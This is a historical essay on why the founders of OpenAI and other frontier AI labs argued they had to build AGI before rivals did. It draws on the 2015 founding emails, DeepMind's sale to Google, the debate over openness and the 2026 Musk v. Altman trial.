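# "Someone Else Will Build It Anyway": The Founding Arguments of OpenAI, Anthropic and Later AI Labs

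## The argument and its origin in fears about DeepMind and Google (2010–2015)

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, about whether anything could stop humanity from developing artificial intelligence. Altman was almost sure that nothing could. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence made public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's own posts. By December 2015 the two men and a group of researchers had started OpenAI.

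OpenAI is one of several companies whose founders have called advanced AI a danger to humanity and then set out to build it. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, who left OpenAI in 2018, later started xAI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of these years, called it a "brain-stretching paradox" that the people who say they fear the technology most are among those most determined to create it.

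Such companies, called frontier labs, train AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Their usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual or economically valuable work, though each lab words the definition differently. Both critics and founders describe the labs as being in a race, meaning that each lab develops or releases models faster than it would choose to without the others.

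The founders' way out of the paradox is the argument in Altman's email, the rival-will-build-it argument. Written out in full it has four steps:

1. Someone will build the technology whatever we do.
2. The likely builder is worse than we are.
3. Our entry changes who builds it, or how they build it.
4. Our entry does not make things worse by hastening the technology's arrival.

Altman stated that nobody could stop AI. He implied, without giving a reason, that Google was the wrong company to build it first. He then asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers, so that someone else would. He did not address whether a new project would bring AI sooner, which is the fourth step of the argument and the one critics attack.

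### DeepMind and its sale to Google

Within Google, Musk worried most about DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in January 2014. DeepMind's founders had also worried about AGI from the start. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, founded the company in November 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Its mission, according to Hodson's profile *DeepMind and Google* in The Economist's magazine 1843, was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. *Machine learning*, an Economist article, noted Legg's prediction that AI running amok would be this century's biggest existential risk to humans. Metz and colleagues write that all three founders had links to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and a leader of the Rationalist community, and that they believed their grasp of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the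 world. Suleyman saw no contradiction between fearing AI and building it. He told the newspaper that the benefits were huge and that the job was to reduce the downsides without pausing the work.

This is close to what Altman argued five years later, except that DeepMind's founders claimed only that they were the right people to build AGI, not that someone worse was about to build it. They could hardly have made the second claim in 2010, when few people took AGI seriously and DeepMind had no obvious rival. DeepMind itself became the worse rival in that argument once Google owned it.

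DeepMind's early money came from people with quite different motives. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the venture investor Peter Thiel, who put in £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind first raised. Thiel was not much afraid of AI. Hodson reports that in a 2009 talk he said he worried more that the Singularity, the runaway growth in machine intelligence that some futurists expect to follow AGI, would take too long to come. He thought the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline.

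Musk invested in DeepMind out of alarm. About two years after the Thiel deal, Hassabis visited SpaceX, and over lunch in the canteen Musk explained that a colony on Mars would preserve humanity if a catastrophe struck the Earth. Hassabis answered that superintelligent machines might be one such catastrophe and might follow people to Mars. According to *The control key* (2023), TIME's extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, Musk was silent for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and put $5 million into DeepMind "as a way to monitor what it was doing". Metz and colleagues similarly report that he wanted to be closer to the creation of the technology.

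The investment let Musk follow DeepMind's work but gave him no control over it, and it may have helped bring about the sale to Google that he later fought. According to the same extract, a few weeks after the lunch Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then chief executive, who had been his friend for more than a decade. *Book review*, an online essay on Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, suggests that Musk's boasting about his stake possibly played an important part in prompting Google to buy the company. Page also saw a demonstration of DeepMind's program playing Atari games.

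Sources disagree about why DeepMind sold. Metz and colleagues trace the decision to the price of talent. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor whose image-recognition program had just startled the field, auctioned his services and those of two students to the big technology companies. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best guard against the technology becoming dangerous, but he now decided he had to sell. The essay on Mallaby's book also describes tightening funds, with Thiel declining to invest further by late 2012. Hodson reports instead that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a business model in which games would pay for research. Financial pressure seems the more plausible explanation given what Google had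 just paid for three people, though Hodson drew on 25 sources, most of them speaking anonymously.

The founders set two conditions for any buyer. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more money but would not accept the conditions, so they sold to Google, for a sum reported as between $500 million and $650 million. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported the board's creation on 26 January 2014.

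Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor who was not privy to the negotiations, said in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* that DeepMind chose Google over a higher offer partly because it was promised a neutral board. The essay on Mallaby's book puts more weight on computing power, which Google could credibly supply, and on Hassabis's impression that Zuckerberg could not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

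Musk tried to stop the sale. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023), summarising Isaacson's book, reports that he told Hassabis, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". He also tried to buy DeepMind himself, and failed. Mallaby, in an unkind reading, writes that Musk was still bitter a year later and wanted nobody to build AI if he could not. Even if Mallaby is wrong about Musk's motives, the founding argument has a difficulty, because the person who judges that the likely builder is worse may also have wanted to build AI himself.

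### The quarrel between Musk and Page

Musk traces OpenAI to an argument with Page about whether machines might replace people, in which he says Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Musk told the story to the podcaster Lex Fridman, as Fortune (2023) reported, and repeated it under oath on 28 April 2026, as the first witness in his suit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him telling the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist' [sic]". *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (Axios, 2026) noted that he had often told the story before.

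Musk is not the only source for the story. Metz and colleagues interviewed two guests from his 44th birthday party, a three-day event in Napa Valley in July 2015, and they place the argument there, beside a fire pit after dinner, with some of the thirty or more guests listening. In their account, Page described a utopia in which humans merge with intelligent machines and many kinds of intelligence compete for resources, with the best winning. Musk said that this would mean the end of humanity. Page insisted that his utopia was worth pursuing and then, frustrated, called Musk a "specieist".

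Page sounded much colder in Musk's testimony. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had thought this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. Musk is the only source for that answer, and he was testifying as a plaintiff seeking more than $150 billion.

None of these accounts includes a reply from Page. CNN asked Google for comment on the testimony, but Gold, Delouya and Maruf reported no response in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*. Page's side of the quarrel is therefore known only from what Musk and the party guests remember.

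Isaacson's biography places the clash at a birthday celebration in 2013, before Google owned DeepMind, which would explain why Musk then urged Hassabis not to sell. The newspaper and Musk's own testimony put it in 2015. If July 2015 is right, the insult came more than a month after Altman proposed that someone other than Google should build AI first, so the idea cannot have begun there, though the insult may have strengthened Musk's resolve. The two men quite possibly argued more than once. Musk told Tucker Carlson in 2023 that he used to stay at Page's house in Palo Alto and talk with him about AI safety late into the night.

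By Musk's own account, the word did not end the friendship either. Metz and colleagues write that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party. But in a September 2025 deposition, quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk said that Page stopped being his friend because OpenAI had recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI scientists. He told Isaacson that there would have been no need for "some countervailing force" if Page had not been "so cavalier about AI safety".

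### Why a single leader looked dangerous

The fear of Google had two parts. Musk thought the man in charge did not mind the risk, a worry that a more careful lab would answer. The other fear was about concentrated power, and it would have applied to a careful owner too. Sutskever later wrote to Musk that both of them feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". This second fear called for another strong lab of almost any kind, so that the first would not be the only one.

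Both parts assumed that Google was far ahead. Musk told Fridman that after buying DeepMind it had "probably two-thirds" of the world's AI researchers, and he told Carlson that DeepMind controlled about three-quarters of AI talent. He gave no basis for either figure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his testimony that Google had all the money, all the computers and all the talent. Musk had a stake in the lawsuit, but Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which Musk was also suing, agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google was by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015. Nadella noted that Google had both DeepMind and a second large research group, Google Brain.

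Musk was also worried because Google was a for-profit company with closed-source code, and he thought the profit motive could be dangerous in AI. He told CNBC in 2023 that he had wanted OpenAI to be the opposite, an open-source nonprofit.

Hassabis drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar fears. Mallaby writes that he shared the view that a "singleton", one project well ahead of everyone else, offered the best chance of safe AI, and that he occasionally talked of gathering an elite group of scientists in a secluded research centre to work on nothing else. A project without close rivals can take its time. On this view a strong second lab was itself dangerous, because it would start a race. The disagreement depends on whether one trusts the people inside the single project, and therefore on what could make them keep their promises after Google had bought DeepMind.

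### What DeepMind and Google offered as safeguards

DeepMind's answer was the ethics board. Hodson reported, citing a person familiar with the deal, that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. It gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if it was ever built, and barred Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. If the agreement worked as described, it addressed the worry about power more directly than a rival lab could, because it denied Page control of DeepMind's AGI. DeepMind would not discuss the details, but told Hodson that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

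The companies revealed little in public. In January 2016 Hassabis said that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", but that it was internal, its purpose so far was mainly to educate its members, and nothing major enough to announce had happened. In a press profile from the same year, reproduced on the blog pbokelly (2016), he described a board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, promised their names "shortly", and said he planned a similar external board for several companies to share. Three years after the sale The Guardian still had no names, though it had asked both companies repeatedly. Hassabis's remarks were the only answer it had received on the record. A spokesperson then said that outside experts needed time to learn the field.

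Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had warned about the dangers of superintelligent AI, defended the board's secrecy. He said the board dealt with long-term questions, so getting it right mattered more than speed, and he could not think of another small company that had persuaded a large buyer to accept such a board. Both points are fair, but a secret board cannot reassure outsiders, however conscientious its members are.

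Later events count against the safeguard. DeepMind's health division had a separate review panel, whose members could speak publicly. One of them, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 over concerns that it was closer to window-dressing than to oversight, according to Hodson's sources. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, said it had delivered "more radical governance" than Bracken expected. In November 2018 Google absorbed the division into its own health business, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that nobody would ever link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind said no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent.

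In 2021, Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended talks in which DeepMind's managers had sought more independence, with options that included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Singh (2021) wrote in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The founders had asked for an independent board, so this outcome supports those who had doubted that Google could be bound by its own promises. It is weaker evidence for the other half of Musk's complaint, that Google was a reckless builder.

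Musk was better placed than almost anyone to judge the board because he attended its first meeting, held on 14 August 2015 in a conference room just outside his office at SpaceX. Page, who had quarrelled with Musk at the party about a month before, also attended, as did Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and later an OpenAI board member. Within four months Musk had helped to launch a competitor. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because he thought Musk and Hoffman had come as guests in good faith, listened to DeepMind's plans, and then used what they heard against him.

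## OpenAI's founding: the emails of 2015 and the testimony of 2026

Seven weeks before DeepMind's ethics board met at SpaceX in August 2015, Musk agreed to Altman's plan for a rival lab. The emails about that plan are the best evidence of what the founders thought at the time, because they wrote them before OpenAI had products, investors or a lawsuit to defend. But the public has only the emails that each side in Musk's lawsuit chose to file or publish, which are collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

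The choice of emails can change the impression of what Musk wanted. OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (December 2024) includes only one exchange from November 2015, in which Musk wrote that a "standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better than what Altman had proposed. (A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.) The post omits another email from that month, in which Musk favoured an "independent, pure play 501c3", meaning a tax-exempt charity. That email became public as a trial exhibit, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises it.

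The lawsuit was also about money and corporate form, so neither side had much reason to submit emails about whether a new lab would bring AGI closer. The founders may have discussed this even if the published emails don't mention it.

### Altman's plan of June 2015

Musk answered Altman's email of 25 May within two hours, writing that the idea was "Probably worth a conversation". Altman had suggested that the technology should belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, while the people working on it earned what they might at a successful start-up. On 24 June he sent a fuller plan. The lab would try to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future that seemed safest. He wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain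 View.

A lab that aims to create the first general AI has to beat Google to it. This goal is more ambitious than making AI safer, and a careful lab that came second would not have met it. The plan therefore committed the founders to a race from the start, whatever they hoped to do with the AI.

Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The researchers would get a salary and shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Musk replied the same evening, "Agree on all".

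Altman's plan did not fit its aim very well, because he wanted power over AI to be widely spread but left the hardest decisions to five people from the technology business. DeepMind's founders had also asked the world to rely on a small board. The main difference was that Altman's five would not answer to a parent company with shareholders.

In his May email, Altman wrote that the lab would obviously comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. In June he referred to a "regulation letter", evidently a public call for constraints on AI. He advised waiting until the lab was under way, then releasing the letter with a message that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He was happy to leave Musk off as a signatory, and he suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out.

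The founders considered regulation, but they saw it as something to add to the lab later. In the published emails of 2015, no one asks whether rules might slow Google down or make a new lab unnecessary, and no one discusses changing Google from within. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind and had a place on its ethics board, but he did not mention working through either when he wrote to Altman that autumn.

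### Structure, money and the launch text

By October the two men were discussing money. According to The Verge, Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk and hoped to secure Gates the following week. He doubted that Zuckerberg would contribute, because Facebook had its own AI lab. It is odd that Altman considered him at all, since The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that evidence submitted before the trial showed Musk and Altman agreeing to build AI more responsibly than the companies that Zuckerberg and Google's founders controlled.

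Altman also proposed a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first members and up to three more to join over the next year. He called it the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. Musk answered that governance was critical, because he did not want to fund something that turned out to be going in the wrong direction.

On 20 November Altman gave this safeguard to the lab's ordinary board of directors. He, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board and later elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. The rule constrained release but not what the lab could build or how fast, although Musk feared that the machines themselves might get out of control.

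Musk's reply that day was the one OpenAI later published. He wanted the lab to be independent of Y Combinator and thought paying people partly in Y Combinator stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". In the other November email, in which he favoured a charity, he still expected the lab to bring in more revenue than it spent one day, with the surplus going into its cash reserves. He suggested the name "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term threat to human existence, then action should follow belief.

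Greg Brockman, who was recruiting the first staff, sent Musk a draft of the announcement on 22 November. Brockman wanted the lab to enter the field as a neutral group that would collaborate widely and shift the conversation towards "humanity winning" rather than any one company doing so. Musk liked the draft but thought $100 million would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment instead and promised, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

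Musk chose the $1 billion figure partly for how it would look beside rivals' budgets, and the money came slowly. *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines* (Lashinsky, 2015) reported at the launch that the founders would spend up to $1 billion but would increase spending slowly. Eleven weeks later, according to Tech Emails' index of the court documents, Altman asked Musk whether he could give $20 million a year for three years. Mint put Musk's eventual contribution at roughly $40 million and contrasted it with his public pledge of $1 billion. The contrast is slightly unfair to Musk because the public figure covered all the donors, but he had privately guaranteed to cover the rest and had written that the guarantee was "real".

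On 8 December Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the release's opening paragraphs. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. His draft described a nonprofit that would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". It would spread AI as broadly as possible, as an extension of individual human wills, to keep the power of digital intelligence from becoming too concentrated. Altman's version was shorter and made the same points. The Verge judged that the final text stayed close to Musk's.

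Neither draft mentions Google or DeepMind, and neither includes the claim that opened the correspondence, that nobody could stop AI. Readers would have learned what the founders wanted to do with AI, but not why they thought they had to build it. Lashinsky also passed on a colleague's early criticism of the launch, that the project had plenty of technology celebrities but no policymakers or consumer advocates.

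### The contest for researchers

OpenAI and DeepMind first competed for researchers, because of how OpenAI's founders thought AI would come about. Sutskever wrote in February 2016 that nobody could yet build AI because the field lacked key ideas, that powerful ideas came from top people, and that large computer clusters mattered less. On that view, the lab that hired the best researchers would probably win.

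Two hours before the announcement on 11 December, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it". He said DeepMind's people were "literally cornering" recruits at NIPS, the field's main research conference, and asked whether Musk objected to raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk first asked whether Sutskever had given a solid yes, and Altman soon reported that Sutskever had just given his word. That afternoon Musk wrote to the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had right on their side.

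The emails contain only Altman's side of this, and he was passing on a rumour. OpenAI acted on it anyway. Brockman later recalled that the day after the launch the company raised every founding member's salary by $100,000, from $175,000, and asked each of them to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Ten weeks later he sent Musk a list of what other companies were paying:

| Position | Pay, as Brockman described it in February 2016 |
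|---|---|
| OpenAI founding team | $275,000 salary, plus 0.25% of Y Combinator stock |
| New OpenAI hires | $175,000 salary, plus a $125,000 annual bonus or the equivalent in stock |
| John Schulman's offer from DeepMind | $250,000 a year in total; he thought he could easily get $300,000 |
| Wojciech Zaremba's offer from Facebook | about $1.25 million a year, made verbally |
| Andrew Tulloch at Facebook | $800,000 a year, much of it in stock |
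| Ian Goodfellow at Google | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year |

Google had offered Sutskever even more. At the trial, he confirmed turning down a $6 million salary there (Observer, *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*, 2026). Musk has called Sutskever's recruitment "the linchpin" of OpenAI's success.

Brockman asked Musk whether to hold firm on pay when candidates negotiated. Musk told him to go higher, because otherwise they would "get whipped by Deepmind", and said he was fine with whatever it took to bring in the best people. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won, "with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". Hassabis did think a single leading project might be the safest way to build AGI, but Musk offered no evidence that DeepMind wanted to rule the world.

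The bidding for AI talent began before OpenAI was founded, as Google had paid $44 million for Hinton and his two students three years earlier. But OpenAI added another bidder, and it raised its own base salaries by more than half in a day on the rumour of a response from DeepMind. Higher pay does not by itself bring AGI sooner, and OpenAI's recruits took less money than they could have had elsewhere.

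Other emails come closer to describing a race. On 19 February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" rose every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant in the next six to nine months, so that key talent would take notice. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That rule is sensible for one company, but if every lab follows it, each hurries to stay ahead of rivals it overestimates. Sutskever replied more calmly that the lab could produce a conventionally significant result in that time, but that a result that changed the field would be harder and take longer.

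### Openness as the remedy

Openness was the founders' original answer to the danger of concentrated power. A lab with far better AI than anyone else might dominate, but if many people have AI of similar strength, they can restrain one another. Brockman gave this reasoning to a Wired fact-checker in March 2016, writing that many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". He added that he would not claim to have all the answers.

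Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published an objection titled *Should AI Be Open?* On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the published email sent Musk a link to it, warning that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and that OpenAI's approach might "increase the risk to the world". Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever summarised the argument for them.

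The argument, as Sutskever put it, assumes a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system goes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it in a very short time. It also assumes that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. If both are true, a lab that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous, with an enormous amount of hardware, to build an unsafe AI. That person finishes first by skipping the extra safety work, and their system becomes too powerful to restrain before the many similar systems Brockman envisioned can act.

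How much this worries someone depends mostly on how fast they expect takeoff to be. If AI improves gradually, other people have time to notice a dangerous system and respond, and widely shared technology helps them do it. If safe AI turns out to be no harder to build than unsafe AI, carelessness gives a builder no advantage. Sutskever thought ideas were scarcer than computers, which makes the objection stronger, because a lab that published its research would be giving away the scarcer of the two.

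Sutskever did not dispute the argument, and replied within the hour that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the lab neared its goal. He explained that "Open" meant everyone should share in the benefits of AI once someone had built it, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, because it would help with recruitment. Musk answered five minutes later, "Yup".

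This reply answers Alexander's objection by giving up openness, the remedy he objected to. A lab that keeps its science to itself and promises to share the benefits later is asking people to trust its leaders, and Musk was unwilling to trust Page in that way. The remaining protections were the nonprofit form and the board's control over releases.

The founders had left themselves this option from the start. In his June plan, Altman expected an "ongoing conversation" about what the lab should and should not open-source. The founders did not hide the option entirely, since Brockman proposed telling Wired that giving away research was best in the short term but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. His answer left out the part about recruitment. Musk approved that answer too, which makes it harder to accept his later complaint that OpenAI's secrecy betrayed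 its founders' intentions.

### What the founders argued for and what they assumed

Altman spent a single sentence on the first step of the argument that a rival will build AGI anyway, the claim that someone will build it regardless, and Musk did not question it in any published reply. Google and Facebook were already spending heavily on AI, so it was reasonable to expect research to continue. The claim that nobody could prevent AGI is much stronger, because it implies that laws, treaties and agreements between companies could not work, when they had hardly been tried.

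The founders gave more reasons for thinking the likely builder was worse. Nearly all of them concerned concentration: one ring, one mind, one company with most of the talent. The published emails contain very little about how careful DeepMind's researchers were, although DeepMind's founders had worried about the risks for longer than Altman's recruits had worked together. In April 2016, when a New York Times journalist asked for comment on Zuckerberg's remarks about AI, Musk wrote to an aide that AI's power should not be "controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why they had created OpenAI.

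The founders put most of their effort into the claim that their entry would change how AGI was built. To that end they proposed a nonprofit form, a rule on releases, a pay scheme and a policy on openness. These were serious proposals and the founders argued about the details, but by January 2016 they had already agreed to relax the openness policy, which was supposed to spread power most directly.

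The founders barely discussed the remaining step, that a new lab would not bring AGI sooner. Altman's plan made it hard to defend. If hiring a few dozen top researchers could change who built AGI, it could probably also change when AGI arrived, especially once two labs were competing for those researchers. The founders could have answered that most of these people would have done the same work at Google anyway, at much the same speed, but nobody makes that case in the published emails.

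Musk sounded uneasy at least once. In April 2016, The Verge reports, he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, to sell OpenAI an early supercomputer. He wrote that OpenAI aimed to develop safe AGI, while "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". Ten years later he was more direct, telling the editor of The Economist that his effort to stop a single company from dominating AI may have done the opposite (The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026).

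### The founders under oath

The trial of Musk v. Altman opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had persuaded him to give $38 million to a charity and then turned it into a business. Shortly before the trial, his lawyers cut his claims from more than 20 to two, leaving breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

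Much of the case depended on what the founders had promised each other in 2015, which they had not written down. At a hearing reported by Fortune (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had put in tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer said that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust", and the judge replied that it was a lot of money to invest "on a handshake". When she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, she wrote that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up" (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). In January 2026 she said that a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised at the founding not to convert OpenAI to a for-profit (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says*, 2026).

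Musk also told the jury that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, AP reported. He said he could have made OpenAI a for-profit company like his others, but "I deliberately chose this" for the public good. Quartz (2026) added that he would have accepted a small for-profit subsidiary so long as "the tail didn't wag the dog". He admitted knowing about early discussions of a for-profit but said Altman had reassured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. PBS reported that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt cross-examined Musk on his pre-founding emails about a standard for-profit company, and that Musk repeatedly pushed back.

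Altman's testimony had a different emphasis. He said that he and his co-founders had started the company partly because they believed no one person should be in charge of AGI (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). He also said that he had almost not started it, because Google was so far ahead. He expressed no such doubt in his emails of May and June 2015, though he may well have felt it.

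Altman said that Musk had been "quite the opposite" of opposed to the for-profit plan, according to Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026). He told the court that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Brockman testified that his first goal had always been the mission, that the technology was "about humanity as a whole", and that Musk was the one who had sought sole control.

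Asked about the promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit permanently, Sutskever said, "I made no such promise," and that OpenAI's mission was larger than its structure. Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger* reported both remarks. He is a more useful witness than the others because he was not defending Altman. In the same testimony he said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". He did have a financial interest in OpenAI, with shares he valued at about $7 billion. He could also speak only for himself, and Musk's claim was mainly about what Altman had told Musk.

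All four agreed that OpenAI was supposed to develop AGI safely, for everyone's benefit and under no single person's control. They disagreed about whether the nonprofit form was part of that purpose or only a means to it, and about which of them had threatened the purpose by seeking control. The 2015 emails do not settle the first disagreement. Musk's launch draft described the company as free from the need to produce financial returns, which supports his view that the nonprofit form was part of the purpose. But in the same weeks he also suggested a company with a parallel nonprofit, and no published email from that year contains a promise that OpenAI would never have a for-profit arm. The evidence about control comes mostly from the 2017 negotiations.

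The testimony added little about whether founding another lab had been wise. The judge had told the lawyers that the case was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk's side paid $5,000 an hour as an expert witness, came closest to addressing the question. He told the court that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage, and that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. This argument can also be used against Musk, who added a competitor to that struggle when he helped found OpenAI in 2015.

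### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They deliberated for about 90 minutes (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). Their verdict was advisory, so the judge could have rejected it, but she adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. She said there was substantial evidence for the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot".

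The legal ground was the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing a claim. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Because Musk filed in August 2024, he could not recover for harm before August 2021 on the trust claim or before August 2022 on the enrichment claim. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives a cutoff of November 2021 for a third count. Musk argued that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but the jurors decided that he had known about the conduct he complained of as early as 2021.

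The verdict therefore leaves open whether Altman promised in 2015 to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust. Musk wrote on X that the judge and jury had never ruled on the merits and had decided the case on a "calendar technicality", according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. He was right that they had not ruled on the merits, but he also claimed that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity, which the court had not found. Savitt said the finding confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", which a decision about dates did not establish.

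Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI brought a separate appeal there that summer, in a case that accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres by hiring xAI's staff.

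## Why a counterweight to Google needed Google's scale (2017–2019)

The 2017 quarrel over who would control OpenAI began with a question about computing power. In February 2016 Sutskever had told Musk that large computer clusters mattered less than good ideas. By June 2017 he had almost reversed his view. By March 2019 the nonprofit, which Musk had wanted to be the opposite of Google, had taken on investors and was discussing a multi-billion-dollar deal. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the emails in which the founders argued over most of the steps in between.

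### Sutskever's memos on computing power

On 12 June 2017 Sutskever sent Musk the first of a series of fortnightly updates. A lab can use computing power, or compute, to run one big experiment quickly or many experiments side by side, and he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. Until recently a bigger cluster had only let a lab run more experiments, an advantage small enough that a university group could still compete with Google. Then researchers learned to link hundreds of GPUs, the graphics chips that train neural networks, and run a single experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. As a result, the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

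OpenAI's main project at the time was a program that played the video game Dota 2. Each experiment already took more than 1,000 processor cores, even for a simplified version of the game with one player on each side. Sutskever wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to stop compute from being a constraint.

Sutskever made the general argument in a 12 July email headed "The business of building AGI". He wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, he said, researchers lose track of the problem, and if it takes less time, they build a bigger model. He argued that hardware speed limits what anyone can discover, just as a small particle accelerator limits even the cleverest physicists. He admitted that the field still lacked several key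 ideas, but he thought that with enough hardware "the right algorithms will be found".

The whole plan depended on that last claim, and Sutskever's evidence for it came from only about five years in which old ideas about neural networks had started to work on modern machines. His bet on hardware has held up better than the dates he forecast in the same email, some of which were badly off. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and saw a real chance of AGI arriving overnight in as little as four, given the right algorithm.

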